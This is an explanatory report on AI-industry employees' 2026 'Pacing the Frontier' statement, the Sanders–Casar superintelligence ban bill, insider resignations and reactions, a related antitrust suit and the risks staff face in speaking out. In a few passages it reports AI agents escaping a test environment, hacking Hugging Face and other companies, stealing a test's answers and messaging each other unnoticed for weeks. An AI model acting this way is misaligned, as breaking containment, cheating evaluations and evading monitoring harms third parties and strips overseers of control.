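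### What the signers asked for

The signers worried about the automation of AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training their successors. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI could build the next one faster than people could. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

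"Pacing the Frontier" argued that society might need to buy time to deal with the risks. Competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, it said, and nobody yet had the means to slow everyone down together. It therefore asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated.

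A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models had stolen the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. The incident made the signers' warning about control easier to believe, though it did not involve AI designing its own successors.

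The signers did not specify the tools they wanted, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* includes suggestions from several people. Jason Wolfe, the OpenAI researcher who had donated to Alex Bores, wanted companies to disclose more about how they train models and use them internally, and then countries to find ways to verify an agreement. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. The policy analyst Tim Fist pointed out that the statement neither proposed specific measures nor gave evidence that would convince lawmakers, a weakness it shared with the 2024 statement.

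Mowshowitz thought the letter's vagueness was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without believing a slowdown was already necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, called the letter "softpedaling". He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred that wording but expected that many fewer people would have signed if the letter had included the word "stop".

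The signers' comments suggest he was right. Three of them, for example, would probably not have agreed on a bill. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race between developers to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam, who had criticized OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025, did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

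### Who organized it and who signed

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the statement. OpenAI, which had subpoenaed Encode a year earlier, endorsed it.

The statement had 1,134 signers on the day it appeared. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* counted 1,293 on the morning of 30 July, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 in early August. In September, Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 1,300". Most signers had therefore added their names by the first evening, which suggests that the organizers had collected signatures privately for some time.

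akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the public list saved that evening, counted the signers by employer. The shares of staff below use headcounts that Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn and Mowshowitz quoted.

| Company | Signers on 28 July | Approximate share of staff | Some senior signers |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 10% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
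| OpenAI | 330 | 3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google | 191 | 2% of Google DeepMind | Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | 62 | No figure | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, vice president for AI research |

The Google share is probably slightly too high, because some Google signers worked in other parts of the company, such as Google Cloud. The remaining 18 signers worked elsewhere, including at Microsoft, Amazon and the startup Thinking Machines. Mowshowitz pointed out that Elon Musk's AI company was missing.

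Anthropic's employees made up almost half of the total, so support was less widespread across the industry than the total suggests. But support also grew at the other companies. Fifteen OpenAI employees had signed in support of SB 1047, and 330 signed this statement. The number of signers there grew more than twentyfold, while the company grew about sixfold, if LinkedIn's figures are roughly right.

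Several signers had taken riskier positions before. Neel Nanda had signed *A Right to Warn* under his own name, and Kate Woolverton was one of the large donors to super PACs supporting Bores. Ball, by contrast, had criticized SB 1047. He wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

### What a signature meant once executives had signed

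An OpenAI engineer who signed *Pacing the Frontier* was agreeing with the company's chief scientist, whereas one who signed for SB 1047 in 2024 was publicly contradicting the company. The earlier signatures were persuasive because employees took a risk by signing. Signing the 2026 letter carried little of that risk, and almost none at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed.

Executives' support could create pressure to sign. About nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign, so there is no evidence of widespread pressure. But an outsider cannot tell whether a particular junior employee was expressing a long-held fear or joining something their managers approved of. The published list has no dates, so outsiders also cannot identify who signed before learning of the executives' support.

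Some employees still seem to have thought signing was risky, since 267 of the first 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, were anonymous. They may have feared their managers, future employers or attention from strangers online. Signatures from Google and Meta employees are somewhat better evidence of conviction because neither company had endorsed the statement, although senior colleagues on the list gave junior signers some protection.

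The signers also varied in expertise. The list includes a recruiter, several salespeople and a content producer, as well as people who train and test the largest models. A recruiter can have a good opinion about AI policy, but has no special knowledge of how soon AI research could be automated.

The executives' signatures are more informative on that question. A chief scientist sees a company's most advanced internal results and stands to lose a great deal if development slows. Their signatures make it harder to dismiss the danger as something only junior safety researchers believe. However, executives also gain when people think their technology is extraordinarily powerful, and they have authority other employees lack. Amodei could have slowed Anthropic's research himself, so his signature is weaker evidence of personal courage than of Anthropic's policy that everyone should be able to slow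 down together.

### How each company responded

**Anthropic** said it supported the petition and noted that its chief executive, several co-founders and senior staff had signed. It also pointed to its June research on AI systems that improve themselves. On 4 June, Anthropic had become the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It had disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code.

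**OpenAI** was more guarded. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted, it said AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it. It hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, alongside other companies and the open-source community.

Sam Altman does not appear among the prominent signers, but he spoke favorably about pacing AI development. On the day of the statement, he said in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. The next day he told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed the subject with the White House. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he supported legislation to slow AI development, though it named no bill. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described a more limited position, in which the government would have the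 tools to slow AI and decide whether to use them. It described him as "trying to occupy both sides" of the debate, because OpenAI had also just signed an industry letter in favor of open models. In his meetings with the administration that week, he mainly discussed the abilities of OpenAI's next and most powerful model.

**Google** did not immediately respond to CNN's request for comment, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a proposal for an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. The tests would be voluntary at first but could later become binding. His proposal is compatible with the employees' request but includes no way to slow every developer at once.

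Meta declined to comment. On the same day, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that broad access to "personal superintelligence" would protect people from a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Meta's chief scientist had signed a statement warning that developers might lose control of such systems. The two views are compatible, but the men emphasized different dangers.

### Whether staff opinion moved the companies

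The endorsements suggest, but do not prove, that employees had persuaded their employers. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 partly because the bill would slow innovation, and two years later it endorsed a statement about deliberately slowing AI. Staff complaints may also have helped end Greg Brockman's donations to Leading the Future that June.

This explanation does not fit the timing at Anthropic, which had called for much the same thing eight weeks before the statement appeared. Its employees may have shaped that earlier position, but the July signatures cannot have caused it.

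The evidence about OpenAI is mixed. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's language. Axios attributed this work to the company in one article and to its researchers in another. If researchers negotiated the text on their own initiative and then won over management, staff had real influence, but if management was involved from the start, the company was endorsing wording it had already approved. Soares assumed that the companies' communications teams had fought over the text, but he offered no proof.

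The Hugging Face break-in is another likely cause. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Semafor wrote that the company "changed tack" after its agents went rogue. The break-in probably also persuaded some employees to sign, so staff and management may have been reacting to the same event.

The request was also easy for a company to accept. It created no deadline, audit or fine, and gave the work to the government. Any slowdown would apply to competitors too. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signers and "they don't want a pause". By contrast, SB 1047 would have given the same companies legal duties within months.

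But if endorsing the statement had no downside, Google and Meta would have had little reason not to do it. For Meta, an endorsement would have been awkward given Zuckerberg's essay. Although 253 employees across the two companies signed, some of them very senior, neither company publicly endorsed the statement. This suggests that staff opinion was not enough by itself to win an endorsement, even when the request was mild.

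The mildness of the request and the companies' existing positions probably explain most of the support. Staff pressure may have made OpenAI endorse the statement sooner or more openly. A company accepting a binding rule it had previously resisted would be stronger evidence of influence, but the statement contained no binding rules.

### Sanders's letter and the state legislators

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont used the statement to ask for much more than the signers had. Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg on 10 August that the top scientists at their own companies had called for "a pause button". He quoted the warning about losing control and then made his own demand: "Pause AI development." He wrote that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not.

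"Pause button" is a fair, if simplified, description of what the signers wanted to exist, but they had not asked anyone to press it. A reader of Sanders's letter to Altman could easily think that Pachocki and Zhao wanted their companies to stop work. Altman had come closer to saying what they thought.

The companies' own promises gave Sanders a better argument. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause if its models' abilities outgrew its safety procedures, and Meta and OpenAI had made similar commitments in 2025 about "critical" levels of risk. Sanders said that AI had now reached that point. That was debatable, but unlike the employees' statement, these were promises to stop under certain conditions.

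Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* connected Sanders' letter to the employees' statement, but said AI legislation was unlikely to pass in that Congress, especially if it came from a progressive like Sanders. Axios predicted bills meant mainly to send a message, and perhaps investigations if Democrats won either chamber. Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence the following month.

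The state legislators who asked companies for a pacing framework on 3 September used language similar to the employees'. Bores and colleagues wrote that coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier of AI development" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They did not mention the July statement, so whether it influenced them is unclear. They addressed the companies instead of the federal government. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to Thinking Machines, had made a similar suggestion when he signed the July statement, writing that he would like AI companies to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily.

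### The antitrust suit

Voluntary coordination is legally difficult because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, one of the signers, wrote in July that a coordinated slowdown would raise "antitrust issues".

On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California, hoping to represent subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions worth less.

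The plaintiffs focused on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each publicly agreed. The plaintiffs also alleged that the coordination had begun to form months earlier. They cited *Pacing the Frontier* as evidence, pointing to the senior employees who had signed it and to its remark about the "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

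The July statement looks like weak support for this claim. The signers asked the government to act, and US law generally protects competitors who petition the government together. The plaintiffs also said they did not object to companies seeking regulation or an antitrust exemption. The statement contained no agreement to slow anything. It might still help the plaintiffs show that the companies' leaders had a common aim before September. The executives' signatures matter here because a court could treat Amodei's as an act of his company much more easily than an engineer's.

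The plaintiffs sued the companies, not the individual signers, but the case still gives company lawyers a reason to be careful about the next joint statement, particularly if executives want to sign it.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. The employees had asked the Trump administration to support the international effort, but President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described attempts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

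## Staff support for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI. At least two current employees of frontier developers, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, endorsed it by name. Two weeks earlier, researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Several better-known insiders publicly agreed with him about the danger, but their widely quoted statements did not mention the bill.

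### What the bill would do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit anyone in the United States from building or deploying superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the Act defines superintelligence as any system that either outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

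The bill also covers systems short of superintelligence if they have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that this means any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with at least one of these traits, even if a company used it only internally.

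The pause, a separate measure, would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047 and SB 53. It would cover a new model on the scale of GPT-4, released in 2023, if outside estimates of GPT-4's training are right. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

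The department would have cabinet rank and a board of outside experts. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, it would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence and use tools such as export controls to stop others from building it.

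Individuals who violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compared to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. SB 1047, by contrast, would have fined developers. Because this bill's ban applies to any "person", an engineer who endorsed it and then kept working on a banned system could presumably be prosecuted.

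### The announcement and the introduction

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September but did not introduce it until 23 September. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported the announcement as an introduction, although the sponsors called the bill "forthcoming legislation". Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* noted that the sponsors had not yet released the full text.

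Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition seems to have changed by the time they introduced the bill 20 days later, when a system had to exceed human performance to qualify. Anyone who commented publicly between those dates had little more than the summary to go on.

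On the day Sanders proposed the ban, OpenAI released a model called Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. Under the summary's definition, the ban might therefore have covered a product OpenAI was already selling.

The sponsors mainly cited recent accidents to justify the bill. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged that their AI systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies' computers. In the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had reached the internet and sent one another tens of thousands of messages. Sanders's office said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this.

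### Coxon's resignation and the staff who answered it

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. On the evening of 8 September he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He also wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

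The posts had 169 million views by 13 September, according to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told her in an interview.

Mills's headline called Coxon a whistleblower. The term fits loosely, because Coxon accused two employers of dangerous conduct, but in his most quoted lines he was judging the whole industry rather than describing a particular incident. Outsiders could not check that judgment the way they could check Daniel Kokotajlo's claim about the early GPT-4 deployment in India, so it needed support from other people who had seen the same companies from inside.

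That support came within hours. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling systems smarter than the people building them. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered the risk from present models low.

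The 10% figure is a personal estimate that nobody can test. His remark about the missing plan is better evidence, because he works on that problem and would probably know if Anthropic had solved it, and because the remark reflected badly on his own team.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, tried to explain why people would build something they thought could cause extinction. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted him as blaming "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief among developers that less responsible competitors would otherwise build it first. If he is right, each company has a reason to continue even when its staff are worried, and warnings alone will not stop it. This is a good argument for a law that binds every developer, though Marks did not make that argument in the lines quoted.

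Two former Google DeepMind scientists also spoke up, according to a second Common Dreams article. Alex Turner, who had left in June, said Coxon was right and that it had been "literally my day job" to work out how to stop AI from killing everyone. Jonathan Richard Schwarz had left after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies because he thought they were concentrating too much power.

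Jason Wolfe, still a researcher at OpenAI, came closest to asking for regulation in general. He called the pace of development "frankly terrifying" and said no one company or country could solve the problem alone. That could mean a treaty, a federal law or an agreement between companies. In July he had suggested starting with more disclosure. The Sanders bill would instead stop American developers immediately, so his September statement does not amount to support for it.

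### Who endorsed the bill

The Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that "a number of current employees at AI companies" had signed on along with outside experts. It cited a statement shared with the AP and quoted two of the employees, but gave no total. About five hours later, on the morning of 23 September, Fox Business published *Employees at AI companies back Bernie Sanders bill cracking down on development* (Betz, 2026).

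Cerón Uribe worked in OpenAI's Safety Systems group. He said superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". He was already one of OpenAI's most politically active employees, having criticized Leading the Future and donated heavily to its opponents.

Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said he was not speaking for his employer. He thought that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity", and that a ban on developing superintelligence would be "a positive change for the foreseeable future".

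| Speaker | Job in September 2026 | Public statement |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Resigned from Anthropic on 8 September | Warned of danger |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Warned of danger |
| Samuel Marks | Anthropic | Warned of danger |
| Alex Turner | Formerly Google DeepMind | Warned of danger |
| Jonathan Richard Schwarz | Formerly Google DeepMind | Warned of concentrated power |
| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI | Wanted action beyond any one company or country |
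| Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe | OpenAI | Endorsed the bill |
| Swante Scholz | Google DeepMind | Endorsed the bill |

Two is a minimum, since others had signed the statement. But Cappelletti's phrase "a number of" suggests a small group, and the sponsors had good reason to advertise a large one. More than 1,300 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* that summer. Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted that many fewer would have signed if it had contained the word "stop", and the response to the Sanders bill is consistent with that. The comparison is rough, because it is unclear how many employees were asked to endorse the bill.

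In the remarks Cappelletti quoted, neither man mentioned the pause, the new department or the prison terms. Scholz's "foreseeable future" also falls short of the permanent ban the bill proposes. Like the 2024 statement on SB 1047, their remarks are good evidence that they supported the bill's main aim but weak evidence of their views on its details.

### The employers' positions

Cappelletti reported no position on the bill from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta, and no response from OpenAI or Google to the employees who had endorsed it. On that evidence, neither Cerón Uribe nor Scholz was strictly a dissenting signer, because none of the four companies had a stated position. Few people expect the bill to pass, so a company would gain little by formally opposing it.

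Their employers' plans were still hard to reconcile with the bill, which would forbid the kind of system that Coxon said the companies were racing to build. Axios reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra in August, but the company released it a month later. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were asking for more government oversight, but none of this amounts to support for a permanent ban.

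In Anthropic's best-documented response, Amodei said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Paddo pointed out that Amodei then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building, and concluded that the two men had never really disagreed about the facts. That seems mostly right. Both thought AI could be catastrophic and that competition made the danger worse, but Coxon concluded that he should not take part, whereas Amodei wanted the industry to slow down together.

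Amodei's reply probably made it easier for other Anthropic employees to speak about extinction, because they were repeating what their chief executive had accepted. It gave them no similar protection for endorsing a bill that could shut down the company's main business.

### The main objections

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected most to the list of precursor traits. The sponsors had said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, and both abilities are on the list. So by the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already have, before those systems have done the harm the bill is meant to prevent.

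Evidence from November strengthened this objection. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but Reason noted that the bill also covers any system that can "automate" it.

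A supporter could answer that this is the purpose of the bill. If automated research is the route to superintelligence, a law that applies only once a system exceeds human ability will come too late. The sponsors also planned for the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests they expected some existing models to need changes. The law already restricts explosives and pathogens because of what they might do, which answers the complaint that the bill punishes AI on that basis.

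It does not deal with the ban on possession. Read literally, the ban could apply to a business that had downloaded a capable open model, or a university that studied one. Reason also objected that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness is a common standard for conduct that endangers lives, but it is harsh when nobody can say exactly which models have a forbidden trait. The sponsors could fix much of this by adding tests for each trait and giving owners time to comply.

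**Lost benefits.** The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called the proposed ban "a profound mistake". ITIF (2026) argued that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families. ITIF was responding to the announcement, but the final bill does not remove the problem. The loss would depend on how long the pause lasted, which the bill ties to the staffing of a department that does not exist. The last new cabinet department, Homeland Security, opened within months of its founding law in 2002, but it mostly combined existing agencies. A president or Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

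Critics of sweeping restrictions argue that if the United States slows down, China will continue. Sanders replied that avoiding the most dangerous AI would require the two countries to cooperate, and compared this to the nuclear treaty Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. "I think we can do that again now," he told Cappelletti.

The comparison supports the bill's call for international agreements but fits the pause less well. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy missiles together, with inspectors on both sides, whereas the bill would stop American development immediately, whatever China did. Sanders could argue that the United States would negotiate more credibly after showing restraint. Many of the July signers would probably disagree, since their statement was about how difficult it is to slow down alone.

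**Poor prospects in Congress.** Cappelletti wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker AI rules. President Trump opposed more oversight, and the day before the bill was introduced, he told the United Nations that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence".

Supporters could cite a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, which found 68% in favor of the proposal and 25% against. Even among Republicans, 63% supported it. The firm published the results on 9 September, two weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill, so respondents were judging a general idea. The poll suggests that many voters would accept a ban, but it does not show that they had considered the prison terms or the effect on models they already used.

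Sanders also had some allies on the right. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) pictured him at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation in Washington on 15 September, and he had recently appeared at an AI conference alongside Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. These appearances do not show how members of Congress would vote, and Bannon is not a member.

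### What lawmakers did next

Sanders and Casar immediately used the insiders' warnings. The day after Coxon resigned, Sanders wrote that even AI's developers admitted it "could threaten the future of humanity", and said this was why he would soon introduce his bill. He had announced the bill five days before the resignation, which may have added urgency but could not have been his original reason. Casar called the situation an emergency and demanded hearings. On 16 September, Sanders and a group of AI experts briefed senators at the Capitol, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

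Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise, a policy nonprofit, wrote on 9 September that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months and that its top priority was a bill on college sports.

Three days later, The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, was working on an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. The bill would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block the deployment of models that posed catastrophic risks, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons. Cruz had previously tried to stop states from regulating AI but lost the vote 99 to 1.

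The article, from a Pakistani newspaper, credited Coxon's resignation with bringing the three senators together, but they had most likely been discussing the bill before he resigned, since senators from both parties seldom agree on one in four days. His posts may have persuaded them to make it public sooner. The bill, as described, closely resembles the Senate draft from the same month that would override state AI laws, and the two may be the same proposal.

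Thune largely decides what reaches the Senate floor, so a bill with his name on it had a much better chance than one from Sanders. But Thune's bill would address only part of what Coxon feared. He was worried about AI improving itself, which could happen inside a company months before the company releases anything. A power to block deployment may not cover that work, whereas the Sanders bill explicitly covers internal use.

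On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered his administration to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Four days later, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. Cappelletti connected these proposals to the 2028 presidential race and did not mention the staff statements as a cause.

By November, Casar was promoting a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI", and in an interview released on 11 November he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. If the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and its supporters will need a new bill.

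A skinny bill might also appeal to more insiders. The July signers' main worry was the automation of AI research, and someone who dislikes the idea of a new cabinet department could still support limits on that. But when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred to the larger bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. AI already does a good deal of research work at the leading companies, so a skinny bill would still have to set a limit on how much is allowed, which is also the hardest question in the larger bill.

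### Leaving, or speaking from inside

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio published the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, and shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. His advice raised the question of whether people like Hubinger, who had said publicly that the danger was real, should stay in their jobs.

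Coxon's resignation is the best recent evidence for leaving. He was less senior than many who signed the July statement, but giving up his job and equity drew far more attention than a signature would have. Former employees can also endorse a bill without adding that they are not speaking for their employer. And employing well-known safety researchers makes a company look more responsible, whether or not it follows their advice.

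Leaving one frontier developer for another achieves much less. Coxon had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, as Leike did in 2024. Schwarz's refusal to join any other AI company was closer to what Bengio recommended.

Part of the case for staying is that employees have current knowledge of their company. Turner could describe what researchers at Google DeepMind believed only until June, while Hubinger could say that Anthropic had no plan in September. The News International argued that lawmakers found Coxon hard to dismiss because a colleague with direct responsibility for the problem had confirmed what he said. If everyone who agreed with Coxon had left before him, nobody inside the company could have confirmed it.

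Current staff can also put pressure on management at company meetings, which former employees cannot attend. At one such meeting in May 2026, OpenAI employees confronted their executives about Leading the Future, and Brockman stopped donating to it soon afterwards.

A weaker argument for staying is that someone less careful would take the job. Marks had described companies reasoning the same way, each continuing because it expects a competitor to be worse. The argument may be true in a particular case, but nearly everyone in the industry can make it, including people who wrongly believe they are more careful.

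Bengio's advice is easier to defend for a pretraining researcher like Coxon, whose work made the company's models more capable, than for an alignment researcher. When an alignment researcher leaves, the models may advance just as fast with less work on controlling them. Whether alignment researchers should follow the advice depends on whether the company would use their research to make its systems safer or mainly to justify building the next one.

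## What signers risked and what protected them

Employees who publicly back a bill against their company's wishes can lose their job, their shares or, if they work on a visa, the right to stay in the country. California law protects them fairly well if they only give an opinion on the bill, but far less if they support that opinion with something they learned at work.

### What current and former staff could lose

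| Possible loss | Current staff | Former staff |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Possible at any time, as most American jobs have no fixed term | Only from a new employer that objects to the letter |
| Stalled promotion | Possible, and hard to prove | Only at a new employer |
| Access to projects | A manager can move them to other work | Already gone |
| Equity | Shares they have not yet earned, if they leave | Shares they own but cannot yet sell |
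| Work visa | Usually depends on the company | Depends on the new employer |
| Future hiring | Other developers may avoid them | The same, and more urgent for anyone out of work |
| Lawsuits | For revealing secrets | For revealing secrets or breaking an exit agreement |

The main news reports on the SB 1047 letters and the endorsements of the Sanders bill mention no signer who suffered any of these seven losses. But most of those reports appeared within days of the letters and endorsements, and an engineer who misses a promotion a year later may never learn whether signing was the reason.

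Even when a company fires an employee, it can be hard for outsiders to establish the motive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denied. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 led to a similar dispute, though neither case was about a bill.

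Some outspoken OpenAI employees kept their jobs, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who criticized the company's president, and Joshua Achiam, who criticized its subpoenas. Firing either man would have made news, so their experience is a poor guide to the risk for a junior engineer unknown to reporters.

Shares are often the largest sum at stake. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) reports an average that a few very large grants may have raised. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) puts the median self-reported pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, around half of it in equity.

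Employees earn these shares gradually, in a process called vesting, and normally lose the unvested part when they leave. Mills reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares there would have vested. He lost those shares by resigning, not through retaliation, and kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

Vested shares in a private company can also be hard to sell, because the company usually decides when people may sell them. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing about" his locked-up shares, which were a huge part of his net worth. A company can therefore have leverage over people who left long ago.

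Gitau and colleagues point out that many employees of frontier developers are in the United States on H-1B, O-1 or L-1 visas, which depend on an employer's sponsorship. An H-1B holder who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. An L-1 lets a company transfer its staff from abroad, so a DeepMind researcher who moved from London to California on one could not use it to work for a competitor.

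Speaking out has not kept former employees out of every AI company. Daniel Ziegler, who signed *A Right to Warn* after leaving OpenAI, was working at Anthropic by 2026. But Anthropic was more sympathetic to the signers' concerns than its competitors were, and a signer might have found it harder to get hired elsewhere.

As for lawsuits, the closest known case is OpenAI's subpoenas of 2025, which went to advocacy groups, not to signers.

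### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened to take back vested equity from departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Vox's Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement, reported that it lasted for life and that even acknowledging its existence violated it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Former employees who signed and later violated the agreement could also lose all their vested equity.

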